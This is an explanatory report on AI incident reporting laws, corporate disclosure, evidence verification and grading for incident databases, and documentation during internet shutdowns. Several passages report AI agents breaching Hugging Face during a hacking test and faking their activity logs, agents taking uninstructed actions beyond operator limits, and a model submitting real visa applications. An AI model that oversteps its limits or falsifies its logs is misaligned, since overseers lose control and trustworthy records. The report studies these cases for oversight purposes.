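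The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, and the breach caused no physical injury and limited financial loss. The fourth doesn't require injury, but all of these conditions have to be met:

- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring;
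- it did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour;
- the incident demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena are less sure, because the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. They also wrote in July that the public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. This strengthens the case that the deception condition was met, but the finding came after the hearing, and the condition about catastrophic risk would still be hard to meet.

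Arnold and Llerena's broader criticism is that a report is supposed to prompt an investigation, but nobody may know whether these conditions hold until someone has investigated. The threshold also fits poorly with the purpose of SB 53, which *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. A California Assembly analysis lists changes that weakened the bill, including limiting some categories to incidents that result in harm and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

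In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The state followed on 18 November with its own proposals, which aren't yet law. They would expand incident reporting and require independent testing, as the governor's office announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

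### Who has to report, and to whom

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | US federal process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Under design since October 2026 |
| **Who reports** | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | AI developers |
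| **Trigger** | Serious incident, such as death, injury or violation of fundamental rights | Critical safety incident | Essentially the same as California | Breaches, hacks and other incidents |
| **Deadline** | Without undue delay | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Immediately", with no fixed period |
| **Who sees the report** | The EU's AI Office | The state; officials get anonymised totals from 2027 | A state agency | Federal agencies |

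California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law (text on Counsel Stack). From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, combined information. Because so few companies build frontier models, even an anonymised description may be easy to trace to one of them, so the office may have to leave out the details researchers most need.

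OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. Fischer and Presta write that the office judged the report insufficient and began looking into the incident, though it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance isn't binding. The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that those reports, too, go to the authorities, not the public.

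The federal process began when the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and then asked an official to design a process for doing so. Around the same time, three federal agencies published guidance on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify, as would the 20 incomplete visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted to a real government website when a practice copy failed to load. The guidance also covers near misses. But it is voluntary, and Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such events.

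The state and federal schemes in the table target developers, so a welfare office that wrongly stops payments would usually not have to report it. Matias and Zhang (2026) object in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York decides which models to cover largely by the resources used to train them. They would give more weight to how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it can control. They would also involve the other companies that supply and run AI systems, because developers often can't see what happens to models that anyone can download.

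### What companies tell investors

American securities law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose risks in regular public filings, but only those that a reasonable investor would consider important. Companies may be liable if they mislead investors. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether the filings covered the AI harms found in incident databases. They sorted the incidents and the warnings in 18,229 filings into 24 kinds of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare what the company had disclosed beforehand with its next filing.

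In half of these cases, 950 in all, the company didn't disclose that kind of risk before or after the incident. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false answers and crashes, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because when the researchers randomly shuffled the kinds of risk among each company's incidents, 29% of the harms to society matched an earlier warning, compared with 1% in the real data.

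Financial risk is a likely explanation. Tesla can expect lawsuits over crashes, and it had warned of the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents. By contrast, filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, contained no warning that matched the incident in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The harm to press freedom was serious, but readers who lost a source of news would have had little basis to sue.

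Liability seems to encourage general warnings and discourage accounts of particular failures. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). Chincholikar and Chawla's separate study, which Allmendinger and colleagues cite, found that only 1.3% of incidents led to a disclosure about the incident itself. Coverage of risks in general has improved. The share of incidents missing from filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a broad sentence about a company's AI can count as coverage, so the drop is weak evidence that companies have become more open about their failures.

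The study starts from incidents that were already public, so it can't show how many failures companies kept secret. It also leaves out companies that weren't registered with the SEC, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI-specific risks to filings. It cites a 2023 rule that requires companies to report important cyberattacks within four days. A similar rule for AI would produce faster and more specific reports but would probably still miss many incidents at the largest companies. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident at a company of that size may be too small to matter to investors, even if it seriously harms someone.

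### Compulsory, voluntary and confidential reporting

Mandatory reporting can bring in a lot of information. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers' mandatory reports make up 90% of the main American database on problems with medicines and medical devices. But companies look for gaps in the rules. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their laws on reporting data breaches, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the encryption key was also stolen. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13%.

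Compulsory reporting also depends on which companies comply and which look for failures. At the August hearing, the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Even honest companies can report very different shares of their incidents. Suppose one developer has 100 control incidents, detects 90 and reports 80, while another has 300, detects 30 and reports 15. The regulator would receive more than five times as many reports from the first, although the second had three times as many incidents. Ranking companies by these counts would penalise the one with better monitoring.

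A regulator could reduce this problem by checking the companies' records. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and requiring independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. An investigator with access to a random sample of agent logs could also look for failures that the company missed or didn't report. Without such checks, a regulator would struggle to tell whether a company that reported no incidents had none or chose not to look for them.

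Voluntary schemes depend on trust. The best-known example is the American aviation system in which pilots and other staff report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA's railway version attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that the AI industry would follow aviation's example, because AI developers compete fiercely and their staff rarely have unions to help run a scheme.

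Both compulsory and voluntary reports can be confidential. SB 53 makes reports compulsory and confidential, while the non-profit MITRE runs a site where companies can choose to share incidents confidentially, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Companies may report more frankly in confidence, but the public and most incident databases then have no access to the reports. GovAI also proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. Safe harbours could harm victims if they hid the facts of a case. A safe harbour could instead protect the company's report while leaving the original logs available to a court.

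Wei and Heim warn that a single reporting scheme rarely serves both learning and punishment well, because fear of a fine discourages candour, so they suggest separate channels. Near misses are especially useful for learning because they are so common. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm. A company could report near misses to an agency with no power to fine it, and still have to report deaths and serious injuries to a regulator.

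Members of the public can report harms that companies would rather not mention, or don't know about. California accepts these reports through a confidential portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but SB 53 only permits Cal OES to review them, while requiring it to review reports from developers. The form must also include a question about why the incident meets the law's definition, which someone outside the company may be unable to answer. Most people will probably complain to the company first. In a European Commission survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, and only 10% to a government agency. Requiring companies to pass on serious complaints would therefore reach many more people than a government form alone.

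In its explainer for *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, with an independent agency to investigate important cases. Reports of aircraft hitting birds and other animals show how different sources can complement each other. Most come through one central system in the United States, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

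The combination would need common forms and clear definitions so that companies don't have to report the same event several times in different ways. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and they want the state to make reporting less burdensome. They also call for strong standards on conflicts of interest, which matter whenever a company helps to investigate itself. A database that receives a company's report should record who investigated, what the company excluded from the investigation, and whether any law required the report. It should also record separate dates for the event, its detection and its disclosure, so that readers can tell late detection from late disclosure.

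## Checking a report and preserving its evidence

An editor has to decide how far to believe each report, whether it comes from a company, a newspaper or a voice line, and keep the evidence in case someone disputes that decision. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), from the UN's human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley, already gives human rights investigators a written method for both jobs. The final edition came out in 2022 and seems not to have been revised since. PITG's blog post *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) argues that journalists need their own protocol for open-source intelligence (OSINT), but it still treats the Berkeley Protocol as the codified method.

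The Berkeley Protocol is mostly about photographs, videos and social media posts, so an AI incident database has to adapt it. Suppose someone posts a screenshot on Facebook in Maithili, a language of northern India and Nepal. It shows a chatbot telling a mother to give her feverish baby three spoonfuls of paracetamol syrup. According to the post, she did so and the baby ended up in hospital. Many reports would reach an editor in a similar form.

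The Protocol divides an investigation into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. Investigators often repeat them, because what they learn in one round gives them something new to look for.

### From a post to saved evidence

The editor first writes down the question, such as whether this chatbot gave this advice and whether a baby was harmed as a result, and lists facts, assumptions and unknowns separately. It is a fact that the post exists, but only an assumption that the words in the picture came from a chatbot. The editor then searches for other copies and similar complaints in every script that Maithili speakers use online. The Protocol asks investigators to record the search terms and search engine that led to each relevant item. It also warns them not to read much into a lack of results. Women who share a male relative's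 phone, for example, may avoid discussing sensitive subjects on it.

Before saving anything, the editor quickly checks whether the post is relevant and believable on its face, whether the files could damage the database's computers, and what legal duties come with holding them. A baby's medical details need secure storage, so the editor should save only what the case requires. The editor also has to guess how long the post will stay up, since a mother whom strangers are blaming in the comments might well delete it the same day. If the post may soon disappear, the editor should save the best available version first and continue checking afterwards.

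A plain screenshot or PDF is good enough for internal notes, but the Protocol sets a higher minimum for material that may end up in court. The investigator should save the web address, the page's HTML source code, and a capture of the full page showing the date and time. Good practice is to add:

- the original image or video, extracted from the page;
- metadata, such as the uploader's user ID and the time of the upload;
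- any comments or profile details that help to explain the post;
- the collector's name, the IP address of the computer they used, and the time according to an accurate clock.

In this case the comments could be as useful as the picture, because the mother may have named the hospital in one of them. The picture also leaves out whatever she typed before the chatbot replied. With her consent, the editor should ask for a link to the whole conversation or an export from her account.

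### What a matching hash proves

Once the files are saved, the editor needs to be able to show later that nobody has changed them, and can use a cryptographic hash to do this. A hash is a string of characters that a program calculates from the entire contents of a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" with a capital H begins with 185f8db3. Changing a single pixel of the screenshot would likewise produce a completely different hash.

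If the editor hashes the screenshot in May and gets the same result in November, the file is the same one, bit for bit. Two different files could in theory share a hash, but SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, or about 10⁷⁷. The chance of any accidental match among *n* different files is roughly:

**chance of a match = n² ÷ 2²⁵⁷**

For a billion files, the chance of an accidental match is less than 1 in 10⁵⁹. Deliberate matches are a more realistic worry, because researchers can construct two different files with the same hash under older methods such as MD5. The Protocol therefore tells investigators to check which methods experts currently accept.

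A matching hash can't show what happened to a file before it was first hashed. If the mother's neighbour forged the screenshot in April and it was first hashed in May, later hashes of the forgery will still match. The hash also can't show who made the file, when they made it, or whether the chatbot really gave the advice. It offers little protection against an insider who can replace both the file and the recorded hash. Sending the hash to a partner organisation on the day of collection solves that problem, because the insider can't alter the partner's copy.

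A hash mismatch doesn't prove tampering either. Messaging apps usually compress pictures, so a copy the mother sends over WhatsApp will probably have a different hash even if it looks identical. The editor should keep both versions and record where each came from.

### Custody, access and storage

The record of who has held a piece of evidence, and what they did with it, is its chain of custody. PILPG's *Chain of Custody*, a guide from the Public International Law & Policy Group, describes it as the evidence's journey from collection to the courtroom. The log should account for where the item was at every point, who handled it and for what purpose. For the screenshot, it might look like this:

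| Date and time (UTC) | Person | Action | File and start of hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2026, 09:12 | Collector | Saved the post, source code and page capture in one archive file | Original, 7c1e04ab |
| 4 May 2026, 09:40 | Collector | Copied the archive file to two other drives, one in another city; hashes matched | Original, 7c1e04ab |
| 5 May 2026, 11:05 | Editor | Made a working copy and blacked out the baby's name | Working copy, e93b52d0 |
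| 6 May 2026, 15:30 | Translator | Received the working copy and returned a translation | Working copy, e93b52d0 |
| 4 Nov 2026, 10:00 | Archivist | Recalculated the hash of the original; it matched | Original, 7c1e04ab |

The working copy has its own hash because blacking out the name changed the file. Without the entry for 5 May, someone who compared the two hashes six months later might suspect tampering.

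Evidence can still be useful when its log is missing an entry. According to PILPG, courts may admit evidence with an imperfect chain of custody, but judges give more weight to evidence with a strong one. International tribunals have also considered how the collectors worked, how neutral they were and whether other groups' material supports theirs. A database editor can be equally flexible. A screenshot from a small charity is still useful even if the charity recorded only the date and the name of the person who took it.

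Under the Protocol, nobody edits the original. People translate, redact and annotate working copies, which should be on a separate storage system if possible. An organisation should also decide in advance who can open which files, and log who made each deletion and why. In the example, the translator needs only the redacted copy, and the archivist doesn't need the translation.

Storage takes continuing work because drives fail and file formats go out of use. The Protocol repeats computing experts' usual advice to keep at least three copies on at least two types of storage, with one copy in a different place. It recommends regularly checking the hashes of a random sample of files, though checking all of them is easy for a small database. Someone should also try opening old files now and then, because a file can match its hash even if no current program can display it.

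### Models that change and logs that belong to someone else

An investigator can compare a building in a video of an air strike with satellite images years later, because the building usually stays where it is, but a chatbot may be different the following week. Its provider can withdraw it, or can update the model or change its hidden instructions, often without changing the product name. The same question can also get a different answer a minute later, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random.

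The editor should therefore test the chatbot as soon as possible and record:

- the product, the model version if the app shows it, and the date;
- the full conversation, including any earlier messages;
- the language, country and type of account;
- any saved memories or custom instructions that could affect the reply;
- every run, including the harmless ones.

If anyone can download a model's weights, the tester can save the exact version and run it again years later. But a company that built an app on the model may have added instructions that the tester can't see.

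Failing to reproduce the advice is weak evidence that the screenshot is fake. If the chatbot gives a harmful reply with probability *p* on each independent run, then:

**chance of seeing no harmful reply in n runs = (1 − p)ⁿ**

Suppose 2% of replies to the mother's question recommend a dangerous dose. A tester who asks it 50 times has a 36% chance of seeing only safe answers. Even if all 50 answers are safe, the rate of dangerous replies could be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If thousands of parents ask similar questions, a rate in this range could produce a lot of dangerous advice.

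If the tester gets the same advice in four runs out of 50, the chatbot can clearly produce it, and the mother's report becomes more believable. But only her account history or the provider's logs could show what the chatbot told her that night.

The provider has no obligation to show its logs to a database editor, and may delete them on a schedule. The mother may have more success, since many countries' data protection laws let people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. She or a lawyer should make the request early, and ask the provider to preserve the conversation in the meantime. If the provider says it found no such conversation, the editor should ask which account and dates it searched.

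Logs also need checking, since AI agents can fake them, as they did in the Hugging Face breach. A log that an agent can edit is much weaker evidence than one stored on a system the agent can't reach.

### Checking the source, the file and the content

Preserving the screenshot keeps it available, but someone still has to check whether it is true. The Protocol splits verification into source analysis, technical analysis and content analysis, and has investigators compare the results.

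Source analysis concerns the person or organisation behind the material. The editor first traces the picture back to the earliest copy they can find. The Protocol recommends calling this the "first copy found online", because an earlier one may have circulated by email or in a private group. If the mother didn't write the post, the editor needs to know who did and how they got the picture. The editor also checks whether the person's older posts suggest that they live in the region, and whether they work for a rival AI company or make money from videos about dangerous chatbots. If the person has a motive for lying, the editor should look for evidence from someone without one, though the report may still be true.

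Specific claims are easier to check than vague ones. An editor can check the place and date in "My sister's baby was in the district hospital on Tuesday", but "this app is killing children" has no such details. Accounts written soon after an event are usually more reliable than later ones, although digital texts can be hard to date.

Investigators can check an image file for signs of alteration. Its metadata may include the device and the date of creation, but platforms often remove this when people upload pictures. Forensic tools can sometimes detect edits to the image itself, but they are less useful for chatbot screenshots, because a forger doesn't need to edit the image. Anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser and then take a screenshot. It is even easier to ask the chatbot to repeat a dangerous sentence and crop out the request. A link to the full conversation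 on the provider's website is therefore much better evidence than a screenshot with no signs of editing.

In content analysis, investigators check whether what the material shows makes sense. They can estimate the time of a video from its shadows, for example. For the screenshot, the editor can compare the app's layout with what users saw that month and check whether the model named at the top was available in India. A fluent speaker should establish whether the word for "spoonful" means a teaspoon or something larger. A doctor can then judge whether the dose was dangerous for a baby of that age.

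Evidence from outside the file is often the most persuasive. PILPG describes how the UN tribunal for Rwanda accepted that radio announcements calling for the capture of Tutsis were authentic. An expert testified that people had sought out Tutsis after the announcements, and two more witnesses described what happened before and afterwards. A hospital record from the night in question would help the mother's case in the same way, but three news articles quoting her Facebook post would not, because they all repeat one source.

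### Did it happen, was AI involved, and did it matter?

After these checks, the editor may be sure of some parts of the story and doubtful about others. A single label such as "verified" doesn't show this difference, so it is better to grade separately whether the event happened, whether an AI system was involved, and whether the system contributed to the harm. The scale below is one way to do this.

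| Grade | Did the event happen? | Was an AI system involved? | Did it contribute to the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confirmed** | An original record or independent sources establish it | Logs, an admission or an official finding establish it | Evidence shows how the system led to the harm and rules out the main alternatives |
| **Probable** | A credible first-hand account fits the other evidence | Strong indirect evidence points to AI | The system's role is the best explanation |
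| **Possible** | One account, with little to check it against | The evidence fits AI and other explanations about equally well | Other causes are about as likely |
| **Not established** | Nobody can trace the claim to a source | Someone merely assumes it | Nothing links the system to the harm |
| **Contradicted** | Good evidence suggests it didn't happen | Good evidence points to another cause | The harm began earlier or had another cause |

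"Not established" and "contradicted" should be separate grades. Many reports from low-coverage settings will never have enough documents to be graded above "possible", and grouping them with disproved reports would treat a lack of evidence as a sign that they are false.

The third question is often the hardest, because the same harm might have happened without the system. In the Maithili case, the baby already had a fever, and the fever alone might have led to the hospital visit. A blood test showing too much paracetamol would support the mother's account, but a grandmother could have recommended the same dose. The editor might reasonably grade the event as confirmed, the chatbot's involvement as probable and its contribution as possible.

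Uncertainty builds up across the three answers. If each probability assumes a yes to the questions before it, then:

**chance that the whole story is true = P(event) × P(AI involved) × P(AI contributed)**

If an editor judges the three parts of a report to be 90%, 80% and 70% likely, multiplying these gives only about a 50% chance that the report describes a harm AI contributed to.

Official documents don't always answer all three questions. In *Prososki v. Regan*, decided in March 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a divorce appeal in which a lawyer's brief cited nonexistent cases and included invented quotations from real ones. The court listed about 20 faulty citations, struck out the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. The other side blamed generative AI, but the lawyer denied using it and blamed a cracked laptop screen and a mix-up over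 drafts.

The judges didn't decide whether an AI system was involved, because they held that existing rules against submitting fictitious authorities applied "whether through generative AI or not". The ruling does confirm that the event happened and that the client lost his appeal because of it. "Probable" would have been a fair grade for the AI system's involvement, because chatbots are well known to invent cases with realistic citations.

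Secondary accounts of the ruling handled this doubt differently. Nebraska Public Media's headline, *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026), presented AI authorship as a fact, while the article quoted the court's much weaker phrase, "potentially AI-generated". An editor who read only the headline would have chosen the wrong grade. Legal AI Governance's *Prososki v. Regan*, an entry in a tracker of AI court cases, listed the tool as unspecified and recorded both the accusation and the denial.

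The denial was false, according to *When AI lies*, an article by the compliance training company VinciWorks. It reports that the lawyer later admitted using generative AI, called his lack of candour a "grave error of judgment" and was suspended indefinitely. A database would have lost a true incident if it had removed the case because of the denial, but it would also have lacked evidence if it had listed AI involvement as confirmed, even though that was correct. An editor should still find the admission in a court filing before raising the grade from probable to confirmed.

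Other lawyers have been dishonest about fake citations or their use of AI. In *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license after finding she lied*, Mach (2026) reports on a Canadian lawyer who misled people about using ChatGPT. In November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer for several ethical violations, including dishonesty about four cases that an AI had "hallucinated" (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026). People whose licence is at risk have a reason to deny using AI, so a denial belongs in the record but shouldn't decide the grade. The same goes for an accusation by someone who stands to gain from it.

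### Composite narratives and duplicates

A report can be accurate without describing a particular event. The entry *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa* in the OECD's AIM is based on the INTERPOL report that gives this share for reported cybercrime. The entry mentions deepfakes, synthetic identities, automated attacks and losses of $484 million, but gives no victim, date or place for any particular fraud. An AI-generated explanation justifies the "incident" label on the grounds that the attacks are real and the harm has already occurred.

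That reasoning correctly separates actual harm from future risk, but it doesn't establish whether there is a single event to record. As a result, a statistic about crime across a continent adds one to the count, just as a single stolen deposit would. If AIM also has entries for some of the frauds behind INTERPOL's figure, it counts those frauds twice. INTERPOL's statistic is valuable, but it belongs in a separate table with its source, period and method of calculation.

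Reports that describe both a pattern and individual cases need more care. Suppose a newspaper writes that a cloned-voice scam has cost 200 pensioners their savings, and interviews three of them. The editor could create one record for the pattern, with 200 as the newspaper's figure for victims, and a linked record for each of the three people interviewed. Only the three linked records would count as events. If a fourth pensioner came forward later, the editor could add another linked record without changing the total for the pattern.

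Duplicates cause the opposite problem: several records for one event. Hashes catch only exact copies of a file, so editors have to compare events by date, place, system and victim. A database of *n* records has n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs to compare, or about 179 million for the 18,935 entries in AIM in November 2026. If software wrongly matched one pair in a million, it would make about 180 false matches. Comparing only records from the same country and month reduces the number of pairs, but may miss duplicates when one source gives the date of the harm and another the date of the court case.

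If a database merges reports of two different events, it leaves a victim out of the count, and if it fails to merge two reports of the same event, it counts one victim twice. Which mistake is more likely depends on how detailed the reports are. An English-language story about a crash usually gives the street, the time and the car's model. A radio station in a low-coverage setting might report only that "a woman in the district lost money to a cloned voice", and ten such stories could be about one woman or ten. A matching rule that works well on detailed reports may merge vague ones far too often.

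Editors can limit the damage by making every merge reversible. They keep the original reports, link them to a shared event and note why they believe the reports match. If a later interview shows that the reports describe two different women, editors can quickly separate the records. The links should also show which reports are independent.

### Strict and inclusive rules

A database could avoid most false entries by requiring a court finding, a company's admission or a system log for every incident, but these documents are much easier to get in some places than in others. In the invented example below, a database receives 100 reports from each of two countries. In each country, 70 of the reports are true and 30 are false.

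| | Country with many documents | Country with few documents |
|---|---|---|
| True reports received | 70 | 70 |
| False reports received | 30 | 30 |
| True reports that pass the strict rule | 56 | 7 |
| False reports that pass the strict rule | 1 | 1 |
| Share of accepted reports that are true | 98% | 88% |

The strict rule accepts 65 reports, of which 63 (97%) are true. An inclusive rule would accept all 200, of which only 70% are true. However, the strict database would have 57 entries from the first country and 8 from the second, although the same number of true reports came from each. The strict rule rejects 14 true reports from the first country and 63 from the second.

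The same strict rule applies in both countries, but the entries that pass it in the second country are also less reliable. So few true reports pass there that a single false one makes up an eighth of the total.

Inclusive rules for accepting reports also introduce bias. If a campaign group sends in hundreds of doubtful reports about one company, a database that accepts everything will make that company look unusually dangerous. False reports may also cluster around famous products, because people who see a strange decision tend to blame the AI system they have heard of.

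Researchers who compile data on armed conflict have argued over the same choice for years. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) includes an event only if an organised group used armed force and at least one person died as a direct result, and generally only if the conflict killed at least 25 people in a calendar year. ACLED also records events in which nobody died, and attacks by armed groups that no one has identified. If unknown gunmen burn an empty village, ACLED can include the attack, but UCDP would leave it out.

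The argument for UCDP's approach is that its entries are easier to compare. A death is a fairly clear threshold, whereas the number of reported scuffles depends heavily on how many reporters are nearby. Broad collection also makes quality harder to control. In the 2012 paper *In Data We Trust?*, the political scientist Kristine Eck compared the two datasets and found that ACLED's location coding was uneven in quality. She warned researchers to be careful when using ACLED to study where violence happens within a country.

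In 2023, ACLED's founder, Clionadh Raleigh, and two colleagues argued against this kind of reasoning, saying that narrow criteria hide patterns of instability. Threats, kidnappings and house burnings can terrorise a district for months without killing anyone. The requirement to identify the attackers can also exclude even serious events, because witnesses may be too frightened to name anyone or the gunmen may have worn masks.

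Both arguments apply to AI incidents, but the case against requiring an identified culprit is especially strong. Requiring a name would exclude every incident whose developer and deployer are both unknown, including many deepfakes. UCDP's position is more convincing for comparing countries or years. It then helps to pick one kind of serious harm, such as deaths in crashes involving automated cars, and apply the same narrow definition everywhere. Even then, a country whose police don't record whether a car was driving itself will appear safer than it is.

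### Publishing graded entries

A database can publish every credible report along with its grades for the three questions, and let each reader decide how much confirmation to require. A lawyer looking for precedents might use only entries with three confirmed answers. An engineer who wants to know what could go wrong with a medical chatbot would also want to see entries with answers graded as possible.

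Conflict researchers already do something similar. UCDP gives low, best and high estimates of the deaths in each event, and publishes candidate events monthly before it finishes checking them for the annual dataset. Graded entries also fit the Protocol, which calls for written reports to identify gaps and uncertainties that could affect the findings, and to include evidence against those findings.

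Grades become much more useful once the editors know how often each is right. They can find out by taking a random sample from each grade and investigating those cases far more thoroughly than usual. Suppose this leads to the following invented results, with each entry's overall grade set by the weakest of its three answers:

| Overall grade | Entries | Share that prove true | Expected true incidents |
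|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 100 | 98% | 98 |
| Probable | 80 | 75% | 60 |
| Possible | 60 | 40% | 24 |
| **Total** | **240** | | **182** |

Counting only the confirmed entries would give 100 incidents and counting everything would give 240, while the best estimate is about 182. This estimate covers only harms that someone reported to the database. The editors should also check the share of entries that are true separately for different countries and languages, because a "possible" entry from a place with few documents may be true more often than one from a place where documents would be easy to find. Some sampled cases will stay unresolved. The editors can show how much these cases matter by calculating the share with all of them counted as true and again with all of them counted as false.

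One objection to the grades is that many readers will ignore them and quote the largest number. The editors can make this less likely by showing separate totals on the front page instead of one combined figure, and by including the grades in every downloadable copy. A more serious objection is that a "possible" entry naming a small company or a nurse could unfairly ruin them over something that never happened. For weak allegations, the editors could publish the type of system and harm but withhold the name. They could also give anyone they do name a chance to respond.

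Two editors may also grade the same report differently. Having both grade a sample of reports independently would show how often they disagree and which definitions need rewriting. Each published grade should come with a sentence explaining it, a date, and a history of earlier grades. A reader of an entry on the Nebraska brief could then see that AI involvement was graded only "probable" in March 2026, and which document later led the editors to change the grade.

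## Recording harms during internet shutdowns and other breaks in access

Editors can only grade reports that reach them, and an internet shutdown can cut off reports from a whole country. A shutdown is a deliberate disruption of internet or phone service, usually by a government or an armed group. The digital rights organisation Access Now tracks shutdowns with a coalition of several hundred groups. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, by Rosson and Anthonio, lists at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, compared with 304 in 2024. Myanmar and India together had just over half of the 2025 shutdowns.

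Armed conflict triggered 125 of the shutdowns, protests and political instability 64, elections 12, and attempts to stop cheating in exams 11. Some had more than one trigger. Seventy coincided with grave abuses such as murder and torture, so people often lose access when there is most to report.

The total of 313 is a minimum, because lists of shutdowns also suffer from selective observability. Access Now relies on technical measurements, news and personal accounts, and it learns of some shutdowns only in later years. Indian law requires officials to publish shutdown orders, but outside India, authorities acknowledged only a third of the shutdowns linked to protests.

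### Kinds of shutdown

The examples below come from Rosson and Anthonio. The last column suggests what a person collecting reports could still try.

| Kind | Example from 2025 | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Full blackout | Tanzania, nationwide for five days from late October | Storing files on phones, paper notes, travel |
| Mobile internet cut | Sudan, nationwide during part of the July exams | Fixed-line internet |
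| Throttling (slowing the connection) | Togo, 9 am to midnight every day from July to early September | Uploads after midnight |
| Platform block | Nepal, 26 social media platforms for four days in September | Email and apps that aren't blocked |
| Satellite cut | Chad, three days in two refugee camps with no other internet service | Storing files on phones, paper notes, travel |
| Damage to power or cables | Ukraine, after Russian missile strikes on the energy system | Service in areas that still have power |

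Perpetrators cut satellite internet 14 times in 2025, up from four in 2024, so a satellite terminal isn't a dependable backup. War can also disconnect people without anyone ordering a shutdown. Access Now's *Internet shutdowns in armed conflict* describes severed cables, destroyed towers and fuel blockades in Gaza, where internet traffic fell by more than 80% in October 2023.

Platform blocks are easy to overlook because the rest of the internet still works. Authorities blocked WhatsApp 27 times in 2025. Such a block would cut off reports to a WhatsApp tipline such as India's deepfake service, while the editors' own searches would still work as usual.

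### Missing, late and deleted reports

During a shutdown, some reports never appear and others arrive late. People also delete evidence because they fear being caught with it. All three happened after Iran cut access to the global internet during protests in November 2019. Security forces killed more than 220 people in the first 48 hours, according to Amnesty International's *How to communicate and document human rights violations during an internet shutdown*.

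Outsiders couldn't follow the killing as it happened, and the first counts were far too low. Dyer, Banerji and Gohdes (2020) explain in *In dozens of countries, governments rely on Internet shutdowns to hide repression* that Amnesty needed six months to identify 304 of the dead, and that the true toll may never be known. Some witnesses said they had deleted their photos and videos for fear of arrest, so evidence that had survived the shutdown was gone before investigators could ask for it.

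Iran cut the internet again on 8 January 2026, during a new wave of protests. Iran Human Rights (IHRNGO), a group based in Norway, soon published a count of 734 protesters killed and warned that the blackout made reports extremely hard to verify. By 14 January it had received information from sources in the Health Ministry, and its count rose to 3,428 (IHRNGO, *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran*).

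The total jumped because information had arrived, and most of the deaths had happened several days earlier. In September the group published a list of more than 4,200 people it had identified. According to the Persian-language site Gooya News (2026), 3,356 of them had died on 8 and 9 January, 91% of those with a known date of death. A chart of the running totals would have shown the killing peaking several days after it did. After eight months, about 500 people on the list still had no exact date of death.

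HRANA, a news agency run by Iranian activists based in the United States, published confirmed deaths separately from cases it was still investigating. In late January, its *Day Thirty of the Protests* listed 6,126 confirmed deaths and 17,091 cases under investigation. AP (2026) reported that confirmed deaths had reached 7,002 by 12 February, and Rosson and Anthonio put the cases under investigation at more than 11,730 on the same date.

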